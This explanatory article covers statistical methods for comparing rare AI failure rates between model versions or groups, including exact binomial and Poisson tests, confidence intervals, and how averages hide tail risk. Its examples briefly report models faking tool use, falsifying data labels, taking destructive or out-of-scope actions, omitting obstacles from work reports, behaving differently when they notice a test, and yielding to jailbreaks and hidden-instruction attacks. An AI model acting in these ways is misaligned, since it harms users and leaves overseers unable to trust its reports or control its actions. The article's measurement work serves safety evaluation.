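# Comparing Rare-Failure Rates Between Groups or Model Versions Without Assuming a Distribution

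## What does it mean to compare two rare-failure rates?

Comparing rare-failure rates means judging, from a handful of recorded failures, whether a system fails more often for one group than another, or more often after a change than before. Medical researchers face this problem when they study drug side effects, and engineers face it with parts that seldom break. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face it each time they replace one version of a model with the next, because some of the failures that worry them occur in fewer than one conversation in ten thousand.

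Suppose an evaluator runs the old version of a model on 100,000 conversations and finds 3 failures, then runs the new version on another 100,000 and finds 10. The new version failed more than three times as often in the test, but thirteen failures are little evidence about whether it would keep doing so across millions of untested conversations. Counts this small are common. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared five OpenAI models on about 100,000 public chat conversations, where a single failure corresponded to a measured rate of 0.001%. A statistical test can establish how surprising a split of 3 against 10 would be if the two versions were equally reliable, but the evaluator first has to decide which quantities the counts estimate.

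### Rates, scores and tails

A failure rate is the probability that one use of a system, drawn from a stated population of uses, produces the failure in question. The 3 failures in 100,000 conversations give an estimate of 0.003% for the old version's failure rate, but the true rate may be higher or lower. Even if it were exactly 0.003%, a new test of the same size would have no failures about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time.

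Many failures come in degrees. A severity score measures how bad an output is, with larger values being worse. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use two scores that need no human judgment. One is the length of the response, for models that run on and waste computing power. The other is 0 for a response without any repetition and rises toward 1 as the response repeats the same short sequences of words more.

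In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 outputs with severity scores from 0 to 100, 990 score 10 or less, with several at exactly 10, and the other ten score 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 85 and 95. The tail probability is the probability that a score exceeds a high threshold. Two outputs score above 80, so the estimate for that threshold is 0.2%. A quantile is the score that a stated fraction of outcomes does not exceed, and the 99% quantile here is 10. The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean severity of the worst stated fraction of outcomes, and for the worst 1% here it is 50. If the worst output had scored 100 instead of 95, the tail average would rise to 50.5, but the tail probability and the quantile would not change.

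### One unknown number per group

An evaluator who picks a threshold turns a score into a yes or a no. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with a judge model that grades harmfulness in steps of 0.25, counting an output as harmful from 0.75 upwards. After that step the shape of the severity distribution no longer matters. It may have had a long tail or several humps, but each use of the system now yields either 1 (failed) or 0 (did not fail), and a quantity with only two possible values has no shape beyond the probability of a 1. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set up the problem this way for a single prompt, with one unknown probability p to find. If n uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures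 is

P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

the binomial formula. Comparing two versions then means comparing two unknown numbers, one for each. The price is information: a disastrous output and one barely over the threshold count the same, and near misses do not count at all.

Methods that don't assume a distributional shape, called non-parametric or distribution-free, still assume that the trials are independent draws from the population of interest. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) makes this point for medical research, where random sampling is easy to write down as a formula but hard to achieve or verify.

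For language models, even defining the population that a failure rate describes is difficult. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated failure rates for unreleased OpenAI models by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and letting the new model write the next reply. Their ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, among other traffic, so the rates describe only the remaining conversations. One of the failures they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and then observed 35.2 after release. Both figures describe the same model, and most of the prediction error appears to come from differences between the simulated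 environment and the real one. Someone who mistook the figures for the rates of two model versions would wrongly conclude that the second version failed about 21 times as often as the first.

Eshra and colleagues go further and treat a tail probability as a property of the model together with a distribution of prompts. They generate prompts artificially and find that the same model has different tail probabilities under different prompt generators. They present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will meet the behaviour. A related choice arises with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on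 the first but not the second, because a claim about the wider universe also has to allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark.

### Two sources of chance

Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. A failure count therefore depends on chance both in which queries arrive and in which answer the model samples for each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that the model's sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the population of queries. A rate of 3 in 100,000 could mean that every query carries that same small risk, or that one query in a thousand has an elicitation probability of 3%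 and the rest never produce the behaviour.

Angell and colleagues showed that testing one answer per request can miss both harmful behavior and differences between models. They gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When the models always chose the most likely next word, which removes the randomness, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These last two percentages are not failure rates, because a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 answers is harmful. The sampling settings also matter. Nazeri and colleagues tested one model on one prompt while varying temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

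If every trial uses a freshly drawn query and one sampled answer, the binomial formula holds exactly, however unevenly the risk is spread over queries, because each trial fails with the same overall probability. Repeated answers to the same query break this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a larger unseen population and splits the variance of the average score accordingly:

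variance of the average = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n.

Here x is a question's expected score, which for failures is its elicitation probability, σ² is the variance of the sampled answers to one question, and n is the number of questions. Averaging K sampled answers to each question divides the second term by K but does not change the first. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated sampling can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Miller therefore warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent draws.

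For rare failures the mistake can be large. In the earlier example, one query in a thousand has an elicitation probability of 3%. An evaluator who draws 100,000 separate queries and samples one answer to each has a 5% chance of seeing no failure. An evaluator who draws 1,000 queries and samples 100 answers to each also collects 100,000 answers at the same failure rate, but has a 39% chance of seeing no failure, mostly because the sample may contain no dangerous query. Repeated sampling is still the natural way to learn about a particular query, although elicitation probabilities far below one in ten thousand call for methods that need fewer samples.

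### Small rates at large scale

A failure rate of one in a million sounds negligible. The probability of at least one failure in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

that is, one minus the probability that all n uses go well. With p at one in a million and a million uses a day, this comes to about 63% for a single day and 99.9% for a week. The expected number of failures per day is np, here exactly 1. Angell and colleagues, working with the same figures, use np as an approximation to the probability too, but that works only while np is well below 1. At these values it would make a failure certain every day, when in fact more than a third of days would pass without one. Independence matters here as well: if failures arrive in clusters, say because one user keeps retrying the same request, the expected number stays at np but more days go by without any failure. For a particular set of queries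 with unequal elicitation probabilities, Jones and colleagues multiply the individual chances of a safe answer and subtract the product from one.

The same formula gives the chance that a test will miss a rare failure. Sheahan and Carroll note that at a true rate of 0.003%, 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Williams and colleagues consider a simulation of 1 million conversations and a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The expected count is 0.1, so the simulation has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A model version with this flaw would most likely have a count of zero, the same as a version without it. According to Jones and colleagues, typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

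### Difference and ratio

In the running example, the rate difference is 10 − 3 = 7 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the rate ratio is 10 / 3, or about 3.3.

People deciding whether to release the new version, or how many staff to employ to handle complaints, need the difference between the rates. Multiplying it by the exposure (the number of uses in which a failure could occur) gives the number of extra failures. At a million conversations a day, that is about 70 more failures a day if the observed rates are the true ones. The ratio is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether something in the model has changed. A rise from 3,000 to 3,007 failures per 100,000 has the same difference of 7 but a ratio of only 1.002, so nobody would look for a new fault because of it.

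Ratios are also generally more stable than differences across populations with different baseline risks, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), a guideline for one type of medical experiment. If the old version failed 30 times per 100,000 among another group of users, a ratio of 3.3 would suggest about 100 for the new one, while adding the difference of 7 would suggest 37. Both figures are guesses until someone tests the new version with that group.

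A ratio on its own can badly mislead when the failure is rare. In 1995 British drug regulators warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. The warning was true, but the risk had risen only from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends reporting both the relative and the absolute effect for a yes-or-no primary outcome, partly because doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative risk. Only 8% to 20% of published trials follow this advice, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026).

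Ratios are also undefined when the failure count in the denominator is zero. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count and one to every total before dividing, so 3 failures against none in equal samples becomes a ratio of 7. This keeps the ratio finite, but its size depends heavily on the added half failure.

### Confidence intervals, p-values and power

Both the difference and the ratio are uncertain because they are based on thirteen failures. A 95% confidence interval for either one is a range of values computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, provided the assumptions hold. The interval has to be computed for the difference or ratio itself, because separate intervals for the two groups can overlap substantially even when a direct test finds a clear difference between them, as Greenland and colleagues show.

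A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the two versions had the same failure rate and every other assumption were correct. A small p-value can therefore mean that the new version is worse, or that its conversations came from a month with more difficult ones.

Statistical power, calculated before a test is run, is the probability that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. When failures are rare, power is often low even with large samples. A large p-value from a low-powered test is poor evidence that the two versions fail equally often.

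## How can a mean or a variance hide a difference in rare failures?

Evaluators usually compare severity scores between two groups using the mean and the variance. Two groups can have the same mean and variance even though one reaches a dangerous score more than 100,000 times as often as the other.

### Cantelli's inequality

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. Cantelli's inequality uses it to limit how often a score can be extreme. If a score X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any positive k

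P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

To prove the bound, we first subtract the mean from X and divide by the standard deviation, so that X has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive number u, the quantity (X + u)² / (k + u)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever X is k or more, so its average is at least the probability that X reaches k. Because X averages 0 and X² averages 1, that average equals (1 + u²) / (k + u)². It is smallest when u = 1/k, where it equals 1 / (1 + k²).

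At k = 5 the ceiling is 1/26, or about 3.8%. A normally distributed score with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 5 with probability about 2.9 in ten million. A score that equals 5 with probability 1/26 and −0.2 otherwise has the same mean, 5/26 − 0.2 × 25/26 = 0, and the same variance, 25/26 + 0.04 × 25/26 = 1. In 100,000 conversations, the expected number of scores of 5 or more is 3,846 for this distribution and 0.03 for the normal one. A score that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it never reaches 5.

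The mean and variance are therefore consistent with any failure rate from zero to 3.8%. Assuming a normal distribution narrows this range to a single tail probability, but the precision comes from the assumption. Without it, the upper bound is too high to be much use for rare failures. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 from the mean and variance alone, the failure threshold has to be about 100 standard deviations above the mean, and for one in a million it has to be about 1,000 above.

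### A better mean with a worse tail

The group with the lower mean severity can also be the only one with failures. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and any score above 80 is a failure. In group A, half the outputs score 0 and half score 20. In group B, 999 outputs in every 1,000 score 5 and the remaining one scores 95.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 10 | 5.09 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 2.84 |
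| Failure rate | 0 | 0.1% |

Group B has about half the mean severity and much less variation, yet all the failures are in group B. An evaluator who draws 1,000 outputs from group B has a 37% chance of drawing no failure, in which case every score is 5 and the measured variance is zero. Tests of stochastic dominance, which compare the groups at every threshold, would not identify a worse group either, because A has more outputs above 10 and B has more above 80.

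The same problem arises in training. Developers who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) often limit the average loss of safety across a set of examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that such a limit still allows serious losses on some of the examples. Suppose the loss is slightly more than τ, the threshold for a serious loss, on a fraction α of the examples, and zero on the rest. The average then stays within its limit μ if ατ is below μ. With a limit of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.1, there can be a serious loss on almost 10% of the examples. In practice the average can be even more misleading, because fine-tuning may make some safe answers more likely, and those gains offset losses elsewhere.

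When scores cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits the fraction at or above τ to at most μ/τ, which is 10% in this example. A developer using this bound to hold serious losses to one in 10,000 would have to keep the average loss at or below a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the fraction of examples that exceed the threshold.

### When the average is the failure rate

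A yes-or-no record of failures avoids this problem because the mean of its ones and zeros is the failure rate p. Their variance, p(1 − p), depends only on p, so it adds no information. The tail probability of a severity score is also a mean, with each score counted as 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Averages like these do not hide rare failures, although they are uncertain estimates when there are few failures. The tail probability does not describe the shape of the tail above the threshold, which may also be useful.

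Differences disappear when someone averages over severities, kinds of failure, prompts or groups of users, or rounds the result too coarsely.

The first case uses data from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document that describes the model and its safety tests. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue the same 54,218 coding tasks taken from its staff's past work. An automated monitor then graded the results for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and never at level 4, and it flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2.

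OpenAI reported these counts separately. In a mean severity score, the 34 serious flags would have contributed 3 × 34 / 54,218, or about 0.002, while the milder flags would have contributed at least 0.136. Doubling the number of serious flags would have raised the mean by less than 1.5%, and a small drop in the number of mild flags could have canceled that increase.

An average over categories can barely change even when the scores in individual categories change a lot. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 gives separate safety scores for eleven categories of difficult conversation. The unweighted average of the eleven is 0.922 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant. But the score for hate fell from 0.897 to 0.802, so the share of unsafe answers nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%. For mental health, the unsafe share fell from 11.7% to 0.5%.

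When a test covers many categories, a model can fail one completely and still have a high overall score. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model 25 prompts in each of ten areas, using a testing product from Contreras's own company, Aymara. The best model passed 86.2% of the prompts overall, but a model that failed every prompt in one area and passed all the others would have scored 90%. The models' average score was 95.7% on misinformation and only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. These failures are not rare, however, and 25 prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

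Averaging over prompts can produce a failure rate that doesn't match the rate for any one of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Pooling the runs gives a rate of 6.2%.

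An overall failure rate can also hide differences between groups of users. If 1% of conversations come from a group with a failure rate of 500 per 100,000 and everyone else has a rate of 5 per 100,000, the overall rate is about 10 per 100,000. A model that fails 10 times per 100,000 for everybody has about the same overall rate.

### Mean and tail average in eleven models

How often this matters for real models is an empirical question. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared eleven models by their tail averages as well as their means. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts once. Three judge models, two of which were also under test, scored every answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Apart from a tiny constant, the combined severity score is

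L = −[log(1 − h₁) + log(1 − h₂) + log(1 − h₃) + log(1 − h₄)],

where h₁ to h₄ are the four scores. An answer with no detected harm gets 0, an answer with a single score of 0.9 gets 2.3, and L climbs steeply as any of the four approaches 1. The tail average is the mean of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. These are the results for five of the models, with 95% confidence intervals for the tail average:

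| Model | Mean | Tail average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail average. Without their worst 5% of prompts, Claude averaged about 0.27 and Gemini about 0.30, so Claude did better on ordinary prompts. Of the 55 pairs of models, this is the only one that the mean and the tail average rank differently. The reversal may be due to chance. The two models' intervals for the tail average overlap, but that alone doesn't show whether the difference is real, and the paper gives no interval for the difference between these two models.

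Abhishek and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no pair with similar means in their results comes close to that. Their example of a more than threefold gap compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-Chat, whose means differ eightfold. They also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where the tail average leads to a different decision. But gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth on both measures, and the interval for the difference between their tail averages, −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero.

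The two rankings agree partly because the mean includes the tail average. It equals 5% of the tail average plus 95% of the average over the remaining prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5% of prompts supplied more than half of the mean, so a change in the tail would have been easy to see in the mean. But on a scale from 0 to 100, a maximum-severity failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses adds only 0.01 to the mean, and a set of 901 prompts with one answer each would have only about a 9% chance of catching it. The close match between the mean and the tail average in *SHARP* is therefore little reassurance about failures that rare.

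Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as reliable for ordering answers but not as calibrated amounts of harm. Means and tail averages also depend on the distances between scores, so another scale that kept every answer in the same order could give different results.

### The same query, ten thousand times

Averages can also conceal how risk is spread over queries. In the test of 313 harmful requests by Angell and colleagues, the full results for the five models were as follows, where a greedy answer is one produced without randomness:

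| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the first column, with five requests each, but are ten percentage points apart in the second. Llama looked safer with few samples, giving harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

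This can happen because a request with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 is almost certain to produce a harmful answer within 10,000 samples. At one in 10,000 the chance is 63%, and at one in 100,000 it is about 10%. The second column therefore roughly counts the requests whose elicitation probability is above one in 10,000, no matter how far above.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but differ greatly in how many requests ever get a harmful answer. For example, suppose two models each answer harmfully 1% of the time across the same 100 requests. The first always gives a harmful answer to one request and never to the others, while the second has a 1% chance of doing so on every request. After 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is 1% for the first model and practically 100% for the second. The expected number of harmful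 answers is the same if each user asks once, but a user who keeps asking will get help with every request from the second model and only one from the first.

The two columns of real results differ in more than the number of answers, because the greedy and sampled answers came from different settings. The judge model that graded the answers also makes mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, then over 10,000 attempts it would mark at least one answer as harmful for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. If such false alarms were equally common for all five models, the result for Olmo-3-7B would limit them to about one in 50,000 answers, which is too few to explain the figures for Llama or Qwen. But the judge could make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

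Small changes in a request's wording can also greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite requests without trying to trick the models under test, then estimated the elicitation probabilities with a sampling method designed for rare events. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewrites. An average over a fixed list of requests therefore depends heavily on how they are phrased.

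### What OpenAI's system cards let a reader compare

People outside a company usually learn about a model's rare failures from its system card. Even within a single card, the form of the results varies from test to test. These are some of the results that OpenAI printed for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Form of the result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | Count and total | 34 of 54,218 | 73 of 54,218 |
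| Runs with falsified data labels | Count and total | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| Destructive actions in simulated office work, without a confirmation policy | Rounded percentage | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Successful hidden-instruction attacks within 15 attempts | Average over attack goals | 8.5% | 27.0% |

The counts are the most useful. A reader can use the first row to calculate the ratio of Astra's serious flags to Sol's, which is 0.47, and the uncertainty in that ratio. Both models worked on the same tasks, so a more precise comparison would also use the number of tasks on which both received a flag, which can't be calculated from the two totals. A total can also hide differences between types of flag. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

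The second row comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The totals differ by a factor of 100, but because the table gives both, a reader can still compare 0.17% with 36%. The meaning of the difference is less clear, because Apollo found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment.

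The 0.0% in the third row could be any rate below 0.05%, which with a million daily uses could mean almost 500 failures a day. If the test had fewer than 2,000 trials, the 0.0% means that Astra had no failures in the test, because a single failure would have appeared as 0.1% or more. The table in the card does not give the number of trials, so a reader cannot tell how high a failure rate the test could have missed.

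In the same office tests, Astra's service disruption rate was 0.0% without the confirmation policy and 0.3% with it. One would expect the policy to reduce failures, because it tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The 0.3% could be one failure in 300 trials or ten in 3,000, and a reader who doesn't know which cannot judge whether the policy made disruption more likely.

Scores close to 100% can also hide differences in failure rates. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its higher-priority instructions, but because that score is rounded, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%. A later model could therefore fail three times as often and have the same reported score. On another test, of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures became about 18 times rarer, although the score rose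 by less than four percentage points.

Each average in the last row of the table combines different attack goals and gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The averages support a comparison for attackers who try that many times, but they do not give the failure rate for a single attempt, because the goals may differ in difficulty. OpenAI also plots results for one and ten attempts. For a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), it reports percentages with 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each rate is.

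The GPT-5.2 card's category table has no counts or intervals. On extremism, GPT-5.2 Instant and the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all score 1.000. The three may have no failures, or their failure rates may differ by too little to show at three decimal places.

Some comparisons appear only in words. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's overview of its November 2026 card. OpenAI reports there that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. The quoted sentence gives the direction of the change but not its size.

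Comparing figures from different cards is even riskier. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and test data change. It also builds many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the percentages do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-6 Astra requires results from a test that OpenAI ran on both models under the same conditions.

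## How can two groups be compared from failure counts alone?

Two failure counts, with the number of uses behind each, are enough to test whether one version fails more often than another and to put limits on the ratio of their failure rates. The main methods, developed in the 1930s and 1940s, don't assume any shape for the severity scores or use a normal approximation. Statisticians still disagree about the details, and with counts as small as 3 and 10, whether a difference is significant can depend on these details.

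### The failure rate of one group

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, contains the failure rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For the old version's 3 failures in 100,000 conversations, the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of 3 or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of 3 or more is 2.5%. Solving the binomial formula for these rates gives an interval from 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 100,000. For the new version's 10 failures, the interval is from 4.8 to 18.4.

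The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Its coverage is usually above 95%, because counts are whole numbers and the method has to reach at least 95% at every possible rate. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) describes this over-coverage as substantial.

With no failures at all, the upper limit has a simple form. The probability of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

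n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n uses without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is 3 per 100,000. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is slightly higher, 3.7 per 100,000, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error from the true rate being above the limit.

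The interval in most introductory textbooks is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. For 3 failures in 100,000 conversations, it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, so it includes impossible negative rates and its upper limit is well below the exact one. When there are no failures, it contains only zero, incorrectly ruling out any higher failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of finding no failure, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

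*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this interval for small benchmarks but considers it adequate for those with thousands of questions. When failures are rare, thousands of questions can still be too few, because the accuracy of the approximation also depends on the number of failures. The paper also finds the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice and recommends two alternatives, both of which have problems when failures are very rare.

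The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but it recalculates the standard error for each candidate rate. For 3 failures in 100,000 conversations, it runs from 1.0 to 8.8 per 100,000. But if the true rate is 1.7 per million, the interval from the same number of conversations contains it only 84% of the time, because a single failure puts the lower limit above the true rate.

The other alternative is a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Suppose the old version has no failures in 100,000 conversations and the new one has none in 1,000. With uniform priors, the probability that the new version has the higher failure rate is 99%, even though neither version failed. This happens because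 the smaller sample pulls the new version's estimate down less from the prior average of 50%.

### Thirteen failures as thirteen coin tosses

The separate intervals for the old and new versions overlap, but this does not show whether the rates differ. A direct comparison uses all 13 failures. If the two versions have the same failure rate and exposure, each failure was equally likely to come from either version, so the number from the new version behaves like the number of heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin.

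This argument has an exact basis. When failures are rare and trials are many, each count closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures. Cousins and colleagues show that the probability of any two Poisson counts a and b splits into two factors:

P(a and b) = P(total is a + b) × P(b of the failures are the new version's, given the total).

The first factor depends only on the expected total. The second is a binomial probability that depends on the rate ratio, so the groups can be compared without knowing the overall failure rate. Cousins and colleagues trace tests of this kind to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940.

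The chance of 10 or more heads in 13 tosses is

(286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8192 = 378 / 8192 ≈ 0.046.

This is the one-sided p-value, which applies if the evaluator decided beforehand to look only for an increase. If the evaluator would also have reported a decrease, the p-value doubles to 0.092. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only in the one-sided test.

A confidence interval for the rate ratio r comes from the same calculation. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 10 heads in 13 tosses runs from 0.462 to 0.950. With equal exposures, a share π corresponds to a ratio of π / (1 − π), as *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) explains. The limits for the ratio are therefore 0.462 / 0.538 = 0.86 and 0.950 / 0.050 ≈ 19. The new version's failure rate could be anywhere from slightly below the old one's to nearly 19 times as high.

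The two versions rarely have exactly the same exposure. If the old version has n₁ uses and the new one n₂, the new version's expected share of the failures is

π = n₂r / (n₁ + n₂r),

as Cunen and Hjort (2026), in *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs*, derive for medical trials. The evaluator sets r = 1 for the test, and for the interval multiplies each limit of π / (1 − π) by n₁ / n₂. These are the results for 3 failures in the old version's 100,000 conversations and 10 failures in different numbers of conversations with the new one:

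| New version's conversations | Expected share if rates are equal | One-sided p-value | Observed ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1/3 | 0.002 | 6.7 | 1.7 to 38 |
| 100,000 | 1/2 | 0.046 | 3.3 | 0.86 to 19 |
| 200,000 | 2/3 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 0.43 to 9.4 |

The same method applies to published counts. In OpenAI's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. If the two counts are treated as independent, the method gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.71 for the ratio of Astra's expected count to Sol's.

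The calculation also assumes that failures within each version are independent. Suppose five of the new version's ten failures came from one user who kept retrying the same request. Counting those five as one failure changes the comparison from 3 against 10 to 3 against 6, and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.046 to 0.25. An exact method avoids approximation error, but it doesn't correct for dependence between failures.

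### How few failures can show a difference

With equal exposures, the most lopsided result for a given total is that every failure came from the new version. If both versions fail at the same rate, the probability of this is 1/16 (0.063) for four failures and 1/32 (0.031) for five. So 0 against 5 is the smallest result that can be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test needs 0 against 6, with a p-value of 2/64. With four or fewer failures in total, this method cannot find a significant difference, even if each version handled ten million conversations, so a test needs to be large enough to produce more failures than that.

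Unequal exposures change these minimums. Suppose the old version has handled 2 million conversations without a failure and the new version fails once in its first 100,000. If the two failure rates were equal, the chance that the one failure came from the new version would be 1/21, or 0.048, so a single failure is significant in a one-sided test. This calculation is valid only if the evaluator set the number of conversations at 100,000 in advance, rather than stopping at the first failure.

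Showing that the new version is better takes far more failures. If the new version has none in 100,000 conversations, the one-sided test is significant only if the old version has at least 62 in its 2 million. That is a rate of 3.1 per 100,000, just above the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the new version.

### Fisher's exact test and its rivals

Fisher's exact test uses the same idea without the Poisson approximation. It takes the total number of failures, s, as given and asks how they would be divided if the two versions were equally reliable. The probability that b of them belong to the new version is

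P(b) = C(n₁, s − b) · C(n₂, b) / C(n₁ + n₂, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 3 and 10 failures in 100,000 conversations each, the one-sided p-value is again 0.046. The approximation matters only when failures are a noticeable fraction of the sample. With 3 failures in 50 against 10 in 50, Fisher's test gives 0.036.

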